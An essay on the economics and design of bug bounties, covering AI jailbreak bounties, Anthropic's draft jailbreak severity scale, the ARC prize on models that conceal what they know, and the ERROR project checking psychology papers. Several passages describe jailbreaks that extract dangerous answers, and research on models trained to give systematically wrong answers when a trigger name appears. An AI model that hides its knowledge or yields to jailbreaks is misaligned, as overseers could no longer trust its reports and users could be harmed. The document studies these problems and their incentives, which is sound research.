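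A sponsor could avoid much of this by asking for a number of successes instead of a rate, say three within 200 attempts, and asking the checker to supply the records. If an attack extracts dangerous information, the sponsor may not need to repeat it, because the harmful answer is itself the evidence and the company can check its logs to confirm that its model produced the answer. A lower threshold would still bring in more reports of flukes, so it makes most sense where one success could be catastrophic.

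### Harm compared with what?

An arbiter can't judge how bad a jailbreak is without knowing what people could do without it. OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks that only produce answers that are easy to find with a search engine. Google (2023) had already excluded from payment harmful uses of its AI that other tools made possible, such as finding a weakness in open-source code that a free scanner would also find.

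Anthropic has tried to turn this comparison into a scale. In mid-2026, after an incident involving its model Claude Fable 5, the company said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The arbiter scores a jailbreak on four things:

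- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the level is 0. The arbiter may raise the provisional level, for example if the company has no quick remedy, but may not lower it. This rule partly protects the checker from a sponsor that plays down a finding, although the arbiter still chooses the four scores.

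Anthropic illustrates the first test with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score nothing today, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. A checker's finding can therefore lose its value during the search if somebody else releases a tool that does what the jailbroken model does.

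The scale would also be a poor basis for setting rewards. A jailbreak scores 0 for availability if it took months of specialist work and a trusted checker has kept it secret. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently Anthropic should respond, but if rewards followed the scale, the checker would earn less for doing harder work and keeping it secret. Anthropic has invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne but did not promise a reward in its announcement, so the problem has not yet arisen. A sponsor that does pay should score a jailbreak's danger before considering whether the checker kept it secret.

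### Two prizes for claims without an agreed test

Jailbreaks are easier to define than other AI safety flaws because the arbiter at least has an answer to read. Some of the most important safety claims concern alignment, which is whether a model is really pursuing the aims its developers intended. One such claim is "This model tells us what it knows." Nobody can refute it by reading the model's answers unless they already know what the model knows.

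The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a prize on this problem in early 2022. It called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge" and explained it with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI runs the vault and predicts what its cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that everything still looks fine. The AI might have inferred that the diamond is gone, and its owners want a way to train it to report it.

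The obvious method, training it on questions whose answers people already know, would not distinguish a system that reports what the AI knows from one that reports what a human watching the cameras would believe. The two disagree only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the owners need the truth.

The center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that would reliably produce the honest system. A proposal failed if someone could describe a counterexample, a plausible story in which the method produced the wrong system. Nobody had to build anything or run an experiment. Entrants made the claims and the sponsor looked for flaws in them, the reverse of the usual bounty.

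The standard was demanding for entrants and easy for the sponsor to apply, because a single story could rule out a proposal that had taken weeks. The center softened it by also paying for ideas that failed in interesting ways. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the full $50,000. The prizes led to a better understanding of the difficulties, but the center alone decided whether a failed idea was worth $5,000 or $20,000.

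Later researchers made part of the problem measurable by building models whose knowledge they could check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then tried to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings. That is encouraging, but it doesn't meet the prize's standard because the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers. The prize asked for a method that would work even when no human could check.

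Language models generally improve as they get bigger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in June 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants supplied a set of test questions, and the organisers tested each entry by running the questions on models of different sizes. The prizes on offer were one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000, or $250,000 in all. To win one of the higher prizes, a task also had to matter, for instance because failure could do real harm.

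The organisers announced eleven third prizes of $5,000 each over two rounds, and no higher prizes. The awards totalled $55,000, so 78% of the prize money went unspent. One winning task asked whether someone had been right to take a bet. In the worked examples given first, every good bet had happened to pay off. Larger models were more likely to judge a bet by its result, even when the odds supported the opposite answer.

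The trend soon reversed on many of the tasks. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all eleven on models trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest. As the models grew, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on the question about bets.

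The winners had made no mistake, since their tasks met the standard of proof for the models that the organisers tested. But "larger models do worse" sounds like a general law, and the evidence covered only a limited range of sizes. A sponsor that pays for a trend should state the range tested in the claim and set aside money to test the trend again when larger models are released.

### The pull towards flaws that are easy to define

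When the definition of a flaw is vague, a checker may find one and still fail to persuade the arbiter that it counts. Suppose she can look for a universal jailbreak or for evidence that a model conceals what it knows, with a 10% chance of success and a $10,000 payment in either case. If the arbiter is 95% likely to accept the jailbreak, that search is worth 0.10 × 0.95 × $10,000, or $950. If the arbiter is only 30% likely to accept the evidence of concealment, that search is worth $300. She will look for jailbreaks, even if she thinks concealment is the greater danger.

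The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. A bounty sponsor may then receive a steady supply of reports and conclude that its checking is going well.

To make the two searches equally attractive, the sponsor in the example would have to pay about $31,700 for evidence of concealment, more than three times the reward for a jailbreak. It could also hire a red team to study concealment, so that the checkers would be paid even if their findings were rejected. AI companies mostly do the opposite in their published rewards. OpenAI pays $50,000 for defeating its fixed list of questions but at most $7,500 for the less predictable harms in its Safety Bug Bounty. Some of that difference surely reflects how much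 harm a biological weapon could do. But Google's programme pays nothing for an alignment issue, however serious.

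## Setting the reward

Knuth paid $2.56 for an error and Google pays up to $250,000 for one Chrome report, so past rewards give a sponsor little guidance on what to offer. A sensible reward depends on how much the flaw would cost the sponsor if nobody reported it, and on how many more flaws people would report if the reward were higher.

### Why a selfish sponsor offers half its loss

Suppose a company has a pool of possible checkers, each of whom could find one flaw in its product. The search would cost some of them almost nothing and others as much as C, with the rest spread evenly in between. Leaving luck and reputation out of the participation condition, each will search if the reward B covers the cost, so B draws a share B/C of them. The company loses L from every flaw that goes unfound. It gains L − B on each flaw it buys, and its average gain per checker in the pool is

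(L − B) × B/C.

Raising the reward by a dollar draws in a few more checkers, and each is worth L − B to the company. But the company also pays a dollar more to everyone who would have searched for the old reward. The extra gain is (L − B)/C and the extra cost is B/C. They balance when L − B = B, which gives

B = L/2.

If L is $20,000 and C is $40,000, the best reward is $10,000. A quarter of the checkers would search, and the company would gain $2,500 per checker in the pool. With a reward of $5,000 or $15,000, it would gain only $1,875 per checker. At $20,000, half of the checkers would search, but the company would pay out everything it saved.

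The best reward for society is higher. The payment only moves money from the company to the checker, so society's gain is the harm avoided minus the cost of searching. A search is worth making whenever it costs less than the total harm, including harm to customers and other outsiders, and a reward equal to that total draws exactly those searches. If outsiders would lose another $15,000 from each flaw, the right reward is $35,000, which would draw 87.5% of the checkers. The company offers only $10,000 partly because it ignores the harm to outsiders. But even if it bore all the harm itself, it would offer only half the total, to avoid overpaying people who can find flaws at low cost.

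The figure of one half comes from the assumption that costs are evenly spread, so that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. In the example it is 1. If it has some other constant value e, the best reward is

B = L × e/(1 + e).

The sponsor should offer four-fifths of its loss if the elasticity is 4, but only a fifth if it is 0.25. When checkers barely respond to money, most of a higher reward goes to people who would have reported the flaw anyway.

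L is hard to estimate because many flaws never do any damage. Criminals may not find them, or the company's own staff may find them first. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, measured how easy flaws are to find by counting how often a second person independently reported the same one. They used more than 25,000 reports on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and about 6,000 on Firefox. Among flaws in the versions that ordinary people use, a second person reported 8.6% of those in Chromium and 9.3% of those in Firefox.

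If criminals had a 9% chance of finding a flaw that would let them do $1 million of damage, L would be $90,000 and the half-of-loss reward would be $45,000. That is probably too low, because the second reports came while the first was waiting for a repair, which took about 80 days on average in Chromium and 74 in Firefox. A flaw that nobody reports can stay open for years, giving criminals much longer to find it.

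### When criminals are searching too

*Merchants of vulnerabilities*, the paper by Gal-Or and colleagues that supplied the formula for how hard each checker works, also gives a rule for setting the reward. For minor flaws, which criminals ignore, the company should offer half of its expected loss, as in the simple model. The expected loss is the cost if users run into the flaw multiplied by the chance that they will.

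For a severe flaw, the company is trying to make sure that an honest checker finds it before a criminal does. Its best reward is

B = ½ × (L + kW − r) − N(N − 1)c / (2mK).

Here L is the company's loss if a criminal wins the race, W is what the criminal expects to make, and r is the value of the reputation that an honest finder gains. The ratio k is the checkers' cost of searching harder divided by the criminals' cost, and m is the number of criminals. As before, N is the total number of people searching, c reflects how costly it is for checkers to search harder, and K is the chance that a severe flaw remains.

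The first part makes two adjustments to the half-of-loss rule. If searching costs both sides the same, each extra dollar criminals expect to make raises the best reward by 50 cents, because they will search harder and the company needs its checkers to keep up. Each dollar's worth of recognition lowers the best reward by 50 cents, so a company can save money by crediting finders publicly, though a credible recognition system has its own costs.

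The second part is a deduction for how hard it is to change who wins. Suppose a breach would cost the company $200,000, criminals expect to make $60,000, and recognition is worth $10,000. If searching costs both sides the same, the first part comes to $125,000. With five checkers, five criminals, a 50% chance that a flaw remains and c equal to $5,000, the deduction is $90,000, so the company should offer $35,000.

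The deduction grows as K falls, so a company should offer less for a severe flaw in a product that people have already searched thoroughly. But checkers need a larger reward to search such a product. At some point the company's best offer is too low to attract a deliberate search, and the company has to hire someone or rely on people who find flaws by accident.

Gal-Or and colleagues also allow for an arbiter who underrates severe flaws. If a checker expects the arbiter to downgrade one severe flaw in five and pay nothing extra for it, a $10,000 bonus for severity is worth only $8,000 to her on average. The sponsor can raise the bonus or publish clearer criteria, which is usually cheaper.

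All of this describes the best policy for the company. The model leaves out what users lose while a flaw stays secret and unrepaired, so it can't determine the best reward for society. It also treats the number of criminals as fixed, although a product that is profitable to attack presumably attracts more of them.

### Google triples its top rewards

Google provided a rare test of how checkers respond to money in July 2024, when it raised rewards in its main bounty programme, which had not changed much since 2013. The top reward, for an attack that runs code on Google's servers, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The reward for gaining unrestricted access to a database rose from $13,337 to as much as $75,000. For the least important products, rewards for these attacks stayed between $1,337 and $5,000.

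Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They included reports to Google's cloud programme, which split off from the main one in October 2024 with similar rewards. After removing duplicates and flaws that came from special grants and events, they had 957 flaws from 487 people. They chose the period partly because AI tools for finding bugs were not yet popular and they knew of no major reward changes at competing programmes.

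The number of flaws rose from 35.4 a month to 48.3, or about 37%. A rise like that could be a trend that had started earlier, so Wang and colleagues fitted the equation

flaws in a month = a + b₀T + b₁D + b₂DT + error,

where T counts months from July 2024 and D is 0 before the change and 1 from July on. This draws one straight line through the months before the change and another through the months after it. The coefficient b₁ measures any sudden jump in July 2024, a method called regression discontinuity. The coefficient b₂ measures any change in the slope, called a regression kink, which might appear if people began searching harder in July but took months to find anything.

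The estimated jump was 10.1 flaws a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.0 to 28.2, so the data are consistent with no jump. The slope fell by an estimated 11.0 flaws a month per month, a large drop, but the interval ran from a fall of 30.1 to a rise of 8.0, so the slope may not have changed. In a Chow test, two lines fitted the data significantly better than one, but the test doesn't identify the cause. Reports rose, but the study doesn't provide firm evidence that the rewards caused the overall increase.

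The results are clearer for the flaws Google most wanted to find. The table gives the increase in the monthly average, the estimated jump in July 2024 and the elasticity. The p-value is the chance of estimating a jump at least that large, in either direction, if there had been no real jump. One report can belong to several categories.

| Flaws | Increase per month | Estimated jump (p-value) | Elasticity (95% interval) |
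|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 10.1 (0.27) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 6.3 (0.42) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 3.2 | 4.0 (0.07) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive targets | 3.0 | 2.3 (0.03) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

An elasticity of 7.24 means that a 10% rise in the average payment went with a 72% rise in flaws. That response is very large, but it started from a low base. Based on the shares of each type that Wang and colleagues give, flaws in the most sensitive targets rose from roughly one every three months to a little over three a month. The estimate is rough because there were so few flaws, though even the bottom of its interval, 2.20, is a strong response. The interval for reports of exceptional quality runs from weak to very strong. For high-severity flaws, the response was almost certainly weak.

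Two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, kept roughly the same rewards throughout and served as a comparison. They received reports of 367 flaws, with no significant increase in any type. However, their average payment still rose by 76%, presumably because the mix of flaws or the reviewers' decisions changed, so they were an imperfect control. Wang and colleagues calculate elasticities from average payments, so some of the measured price change in the main programme may also have come from a change in the mix of flaws.

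The overall rise also depends on cloud products. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, but the increases for sensitive targets and exceptional reports remained. The launch of the cloud programme may itself have brought in extra reports, while a large grant to top checkers in December 2024 drew some of those checkers away from the main programme.

### Who responded to the money

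After the raise, about as many new people submitted reports each month as before. Most newcomers never find a flaw, but a small group who joined after the raise were unusually productive in their first six months and account for much of the overall increase. None of the most productive had come from another Google programme, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether they had left other companies' bounties. If they had, Google would benefit, but the total amount of checking might not have increased.

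People who were already taking part before July 2024 also found more of the most valuable flaws, partly because they switched targets. The share of flaws found in Google's ordinary applications, such as YouTube, fell by half, while the share in more sensitive ones rose. Google may welcome this shift, but it means some of the new finds replaced finds in ordinary applications.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing checkers into professionals, who look for flaws to earn income, and people who come across a flaw while using a Google product. The second group needs a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, and raising it further has little effect. Professionals compare rewards before deciding what to work on for the next month. A sponsor should therefore raise rewards for flaws that only a professional could find, and can leave them unchanged for flaws that anyone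 might come across.

Six months may be too short to judge the response. Total reports kept growing until at least September 2025, but reports of flaws in the most sensitive targets and reports of exceptional quality seemed to tail off later that year. Checkers may have used up a stock of findable flaws that had built up while rewards were low. If so, a sponsor that triples its rewards can expect a burst of valuable reports and then a slower flow, while still paying the higher rate. The cause is uncertain because AI tools and reward increases elsewhere had also changed the market by late 2025.

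### What one more flaw cost

Before the increase, Google received reports of 9.88 flaws of high or critical severity a month and paid an average of $2,292 for each, for a total of about $22,600 a month. Afterwards, it received reports of 15.33 a month and paid an average of $7,558 for each, for a total of about $115,900 a month. Google was spending an extra $93,200 a month for 5.45 more flaws, so each extra flaw cost about $17,100.

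Each additional flaw cost Google about $17,100, more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid the higher reward for flaws it would have received anyway. Of the extra $93,200 a month, $41,200 went to the 5.45 additional flaws. The other $52,000 added about $5,270 to the reward for each of the 9.88 flaws already reported every month.

If the number of flaws found rises linearly with the reward, the first additional flaw cost about $11,800 and the last about $22,400. A selfish sponsor should keep raising its reward until finding one more flaw costs as much as it saves. Google's new rewards would then be about right for Google if an unreported high-severity flaw costs it $22,400 on average, which doesn't seem high for a company of its size.

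Reports of exceptional quality were better value. Their number rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month while their average reward rose from $5,064 to $13,017, so each extra report cost about $16,800. That is only 29% above the new average reward, because there were few existing reports for which the higher reward also had to be paid.

These calculations assume that the raise caused the whole increase, which the regression does not establish for high-severity flaws. If half of the increase would have happened anyway, each additional flaw found because of the raise cost about $31,900.

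### What attackers pay and what they could steal

Exploit brokers buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments. Sponsors can use the brokers' price lists as one reference point when setting rewards. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for attacks on iPhones, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). Crowdfense's top price for Chrome was 12 times the $250,000 that Google paid XBOW.

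Pesoli and colleagues point out, though, that the broker's customers pay for an attack that works reliably on current devices, avoids detection and belongs to them alone. Such an attack may need several flaws and months of engineering, and it loses much of its value once the manufacturer repairs any of those flaws. A bounty sponsor, by contrast, needs only enough evidence to fix the problem. Brokers also want only a narrow range of flaws, so most reports attract no rival bid.

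Many checkers would refuse to sell to a broker at any price, and others would worry about the legal risk. A sponsor can therefore offer less than the broker, as long as an honest checker can afford to turn the broker down, but it needs to raise the offer when attacks become more profitable. Google raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million in spring 2026, HotHardware reported. That reward is for an attack that breaks into the security chip of a Pixel phone without the owner tapping anything and keeps its access to the device. The reward for the same attack without lasting access is $750,000, up from $500,000.

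Rewards for flaws in financial software can be based more directly on the money a flaw exposes. Some bounties on programs that hold cryptocurrency pay a share of the funds at risk, often 10%, up to a cap. If a flaw would let a thief empty a program holding $30 million, a 10% share is $3 million. The half-of-loss rule gives the same reward if there is a 20% chance that somebody would otherwise steal the money, because the expected loss is then $6 million.

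The share also has to compete with theft, because someone who finds such a flaw can often take the money herself. A flaw in a browser, by contrast, is worth little to a person with no criminal contacts. She may well prefer a legal $3 million to $30 million that she would have to launder and might go to prison for, but she is less likely to prefer a legal $50,000.

When the reward is a share of the balance and the balance is growing, a checker can earn more by waiting to report a flaw, which stays open to thieves in the meantime. If the balance will double to $60 million next month, so will her reward. A cap reduces this temptation. With a cap of $1 million, the reward stops rising once the balance passes $10 million. But for a program holding $100 million, the checker then gets only 1%, so the reward is the smallest share of the balance where a theft would do the most damage.

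Neither anchor is much use for research, because no broker buys errors in psychology papers and a paper holds no money to steal. The same is true of most claims about how an AI model behaves. In both areas, sponsors have to start with the cost of a competent search and ask whether the possible harm justifies paying for it.

### Why AI has cut some rewards and raised others

AI tools have made searching cheaper, and the simple model suggests that this can lower the best reward. A sponsor never needs to offer more than C, the cost of the most expensive search. With L at $20,000 and C at $40,000, the best reward was $10,000. If AI cuts C to $8,000, an offer of $8,000 draws every checker and anything more is wasted.

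The sponsor can use the same tools. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla attributed 271 bugs fixed in a single version of Firefox to Anthropic's Mythos model, and rated 180 of them high-severity. By comparison, after Google raised its rewards in 2024, its main bounty programme was receiving about 15 flaws of high or critical severity per month. An outside report is worth less if the sponsor would soon have found the flaw itself. If the sponsor's own tools would catch nine out of ten flaws of a given type in time, L falls by 90%, and so does the half-of-loss reward.

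Google's changes to Chrome rewards in spring 2026 fit this reasoning. SecurityWeek reported that some rewards are now a tenth of what they were. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also began phasing out bonuses it had introduced a year earlier for certain serious memory flaws. But it kept the $250,000 reward for a complete attack on Chrome, which still took XBOW's staff and AI agents months of preparation. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, described the aim as a shift towards high-impact flaws that AI can't easily find. Google expected its total payments for the year to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025, so it was planning to buy more flaws overall despite paying less for some of them.

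Cheaper searching may barely lower the cost of finding a real flaw, because each suspected flaw still has to be checked. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of generating a suspected flaw from the cost of confirming it. Suppose an AI tool produces 100 suspected flaws for $500 in total, 5 of them are real, and checking each one takes two hours at $75 an hour. Checking all 100 costs $15,000, which brings the total to $15,500, or $3,100 per real flaw. If the AI tool were free, each real flaw would still cost $3,000.

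A careless checker can skip the confirmation and send in all 100. This costs her $100 per real flaw, and the sponsor has to spend the other $3,000 on sorting. In the simple model, a sorting cost of s per real flaw lowers the best reward to (L − s)/2, where L is what the flaw would cost the sponsor. If L is $20,000, the sponsor should cut its reward from $10,000 to $8,500. If L is less than $3,000, it should stop paying rewards.

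Several sponsors have stopped paying for flaws, at least for now. HackerOne paused payments from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for flaws in open-source software, because AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The project behind Node.js, a widely used tool for running web applications, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them. Intel, which once offered up to $100,000 for a critical flaw, has also stopped paying, according to Antipov's *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (2026).

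Around the start of October, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty. Its stated reason, quoted by Martin (2026) in *Google stopped paying for tails*, was "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid." Google plans an update in early 2027. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that other technology companies have the same complaint. Open-source projects are especially exposed because volunteers often sort the reports. Lowering the reward does little to deter someone who can send another hundred reports with almost no effort.

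In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, split its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one that pays proven checkers more (GitHub, 2026). The rewards for each are listed below.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

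Before GitHub cut its public bounties, anyone who found a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the higher, invitation-only rates, a checker now has to find one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who qualifies with seven low-severity flaws earns $1,750 for them, while the same flaws would earn $7,000 at the invitation-only rate.

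With two price lists, GitHub can offer more to the professionals most likely to respond without giving everyone else a raise. This reduces the problem that made extra flaws so expensive for Google. But a skilled newcomer may compare GitHub's $10,000 with what other companies offer and never start, and a few such newcomers mattered a great deal to Google. GitHub also replaced its ranges with fixed sums, so checkers know what a flaw of a given severity will earn, though it can still add a bonus for outstanding work.

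OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical software flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in its main products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The basic reward for an exceptional find stayed at $100,000, the maximum OpenAI announced in *Security on the path to AGI*, up from $20,000. So the new money went mainly to the middle of the scale, where Google had been cutting Chrome rewards. OpenAI's own engineers also use AI to find flaws, so AI making flaws easier to find can't by itself explain why the two companies acted differently. One possible reason is that OpenAI's products are newer and change quickly, which would leave more for outsiders to find. OpenAI also set aside bonus money for people who test newly launched features, and a five-tier loyalty scheme now pays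 regular checkers more.

In a change unrelated to AI, Mozilla restricted its highest browser reward in March 2026 to attacks that take over Firefox's main process, which has the most control over the computer. Mozilla was also about to isolate the browser's graphics code, so a flaw there would do less damage and no longer justify the top rate, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

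A sponsor that changes its rewards must also decide how to treat reports already submitted. OpenAI applied its new rates to reports still awaiting payment and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. Paying more for existing reports doesn't uncover more flaws, but it gives checkers who expect a raise less reason to delay reporting. GitHub, which was cutting rewards, honoured the old rates for anything filed before 27 July. It announced the change several days earlier, so anyone with an unreported flaw had good reason to submit it at once.

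## Recruiting checkers for published research

The University of Bern's ERROR project has been the main test of whether cash can recruit people to check published research. It started in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs and planned to check about 100 papers over four years. By July 2025 it had published four complete reviews. By April 2026 it had been unable to recruit enough checkers and planned to offer them publication in a new journal as well as cash.

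### From an email to a verdict

ERROR's leaders first pick the papers to check. According to Nature, they look for work that other researchers keep citing, published since January 2015 in respected psychology journals, because an error in such work misleads the most people. Authors can't nominate their own papers or choose who checks them, as one of the leaders explained in the comments on *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

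The team then emails the authors to ask for permission. Those who agree supply their data and code. They also promise to take appropriate action if the review recommends it, according to *ERROR*, the project's page on the University of Bern website.

Next the team looks for a checker with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The checker goes through the code, the statistics and the citations and writes a report, while ERROR passes messages between the two sides. The authors can publish a reply. Finally, ERROR decides how serious the errors are and recommends what the authors should do, which in the worst case is to retract the paper. It posts the report, any reply and the verdict online.

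ERROR calls itself a bug bounty, but it pays more like a red-team contract with a bonus. A checker who finds nothing still gets at least $285 (about 250 francs), according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*, and the basic fee can reach 1,000 francs. Checkers also get a bonus for errors, which grows with severity, up to 2,500 francs if the paper should be retracted. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the checker finds only minor errors or none.

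### Does the budget cover 100 papers?

Suppose every checker gets the full 1,000 francs and a share q of the papers earns the top bonus. The authors of those papers lose their second 250 francs, so the average paper costs

1,000 + 250 + 250 × (1 − q) + 2,500 × q = 1,500 + 2,250 × q.

ERROR can spend an average of 2,500 francs on each of the 100 papers it checks, which is enough if no more than 44% of them result in the top bonus. The table gives the cost in francs at different error rates.

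| Result | Fee per paper | Average bonus | Average paid to authors | Total for 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, lowest fee | 250 | 0 | 500 | 75,000 |
| No errors, highest fee | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 150,000 |
| Top bonus for a quarter of papers | 1,000 | 625 | 437.50 | 206,250 |
| Top bonus for every paper | 1,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 375,000 |

The third row is probably the most useful for planning. It leaves 43,750 francs, about 11,000 a year, for smaller bonuses and running the project, which would not pay for much of a coordinator's time in Switzerland. If most of the influential papers turned out to be badly wrong, ERROR would run out of money well before it had checked 100.

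So far, though, money has not been the constraint. Even at the highest rates, the first four reviews would have cost 15,000 francs in fees, bonuses and payments to authors, or 6% of the budget.

### The first four reviews

The first review went smoothly, partly because it began with a personal connection. Jan Wessel, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, says in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he went to college with Malte Elson. The two chose a 2018 paper about experiments in which people must respond to one signal and hold back at another. Wessel wanted a paper he had written alone, so that no former student still looking for a permanent job would share the blame for a mistake.

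Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, checked the paper. He concentrated on its literature review and went through a tenth of the studies it covered. He found some missed papers, a coding mistake in one figure and several wrongly copied values, but nothing that changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies. They found more mistakes but also introduced new ones. Wessel reported the errors to the journal's editor, who decided that they did not warrant a correction. Nature reports that Wessel also ran a simulation, which gave a 96% chance that his data set still contained at least one error.

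Another paper fared much worse in its review. In 2018 the psychologist Eric Hehman and his colleagues compared police killings across regions of the United States with White residents' scores on implicit association tests, which infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words and pictures. After adjusting for major demographic differences, they concluded that only White residents' implicit prejudices and stereotypes were associated with disproportionate killing of Black people.

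The checker, Will Lowe, found a problem in how the paper measured "disproportionate". It subtracted the Black share of the population from the Black share of people killed by police. Suppose that in each of two regions, the Black share of people killed is twice the Black share of the population. If the first region is 5% Black, Black people make up 10% of those killed, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the second is 30% Black, they make up 60% of those killed, a difference of 30 points. The second region scores six times as high although the disproportion is the same. Anything that varies with the size of the Black population can then appear linked to police killings.

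ERROR's verdict, *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, says that in a reworked model that dealt with this better, the link between killings and racial prejudice was no longer significant, but the link with a stereotype associating Black people with weapons was significant. ERROR called this a major error affecting a core conclusion and recommended that the authors seek a correction from the journal, though it cannot make the journal publish one.

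Hehman announced the verdict himself on social media. In January 2025 ERROR (2025) shared several posts from other researchers praising his response, one of which called it "a model response to finding problems in your published research". ERROR chose which posts to share, so they are weak evidence of what the field thought. But other authors deciding whether to let ERROR check their work can at least see that a researcher was praised for how he responded when a major error of his was exposed.

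Four papers, one of them with a major error, are too few to show how common such errors are. If the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 81%. At the rate of its first 17 months, ERROR would finish reviewing about 11 papers by the time its funding ends in January 2028. To reach 100, it would have had to publish more than three reviews a month from July 2025 on.

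### Authors who don't answer

By August 2024 ERROR had selected 134 papers and obtained permission to review 17, about one in eight. At that rate it would have to approach nearly 800 authors or teams to get 100 papers. Nature reports that few authors reply. Sometimes the data are lost or no longer exist, and some authors say the law prevents them from sharing their data. Elson knows of technical ways around the legal problem but doesn't press them.

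The payment is unlikely to persuade many authors to take part. An author can earn at most 500 francs and may spend days finding and explaining old files. A bad verdict reduces the payment by only 250 francs but could do considerable harm to the author's reputation. Authors who agree presumably do so because they are confident, curious or committed to open science.

In *The ERROR project*, Elson gives practical reasons for checking a paper only if its authors agree. Psychologists often don't publish their data and code, so a checker can't do much without the authors' help, and researchers would be less willing to tolerate the project if it checked papers without consent. He accepts that ERROR will therefore miss many highly cited papers.

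The rule also makes ERROR's error rates hard to interpret. Estimating how common errors are is one of the project's two major goals, according to *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a talk about it by Elson, Hussey and colleagues. Suppose that 30% of influential papers contain a major error, and that authors agree to a review for 15% of the sound papers but only 5% of the flawed ones. ERROR would get permission for 12% of the papers it selected, close to its actual rate. But only one in eight of the papers it checked would contain a major error, less than half the true proportion. The bias may be smaller than that, because authors are often unaware of their mistakes. Still, a laboratory that has lost its data can't take part even if it wants to, and careless record-keeping probably goes with other errors.

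Outsiders could check machine learning papers without the authors' permission because, as Rege points out in *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, researchers in that field often publish their code, models and test questions. Rege proposes a bounty on 100 papers, with rewards from about $5,000 for finding that a model had trained on the test questions to about $50,000 for finding fabricated or impossibly strong comparisons. Three senior researchers would judge each claim. The trial would cost $3 million to $5 million, or $30,000 to $50,000 a paper, which is more than ten times ERROR's budget per paper.

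Nobody has run this scheme, and Rege acknowledges that it could fail. Authors might retaliate against checkers. A bounty on papers with public code might also lead researchers to keep their code private. ERROR's consent rule avoids both problems but leaves most papers unchecked.

### Why so few people want the job

ERROR has been slow to finish reviews even when authors have agreed to them, so refusals by authors don't explain the shortage of checkers. In June 2024, according to The Transmitter, it had finished one review and had 12 under way. By July 2025 it had published only three more, although it had permission to review 17 papers. Slow replies from authors may account for some of the delay, but the project clearly has trouble at the later stages too.

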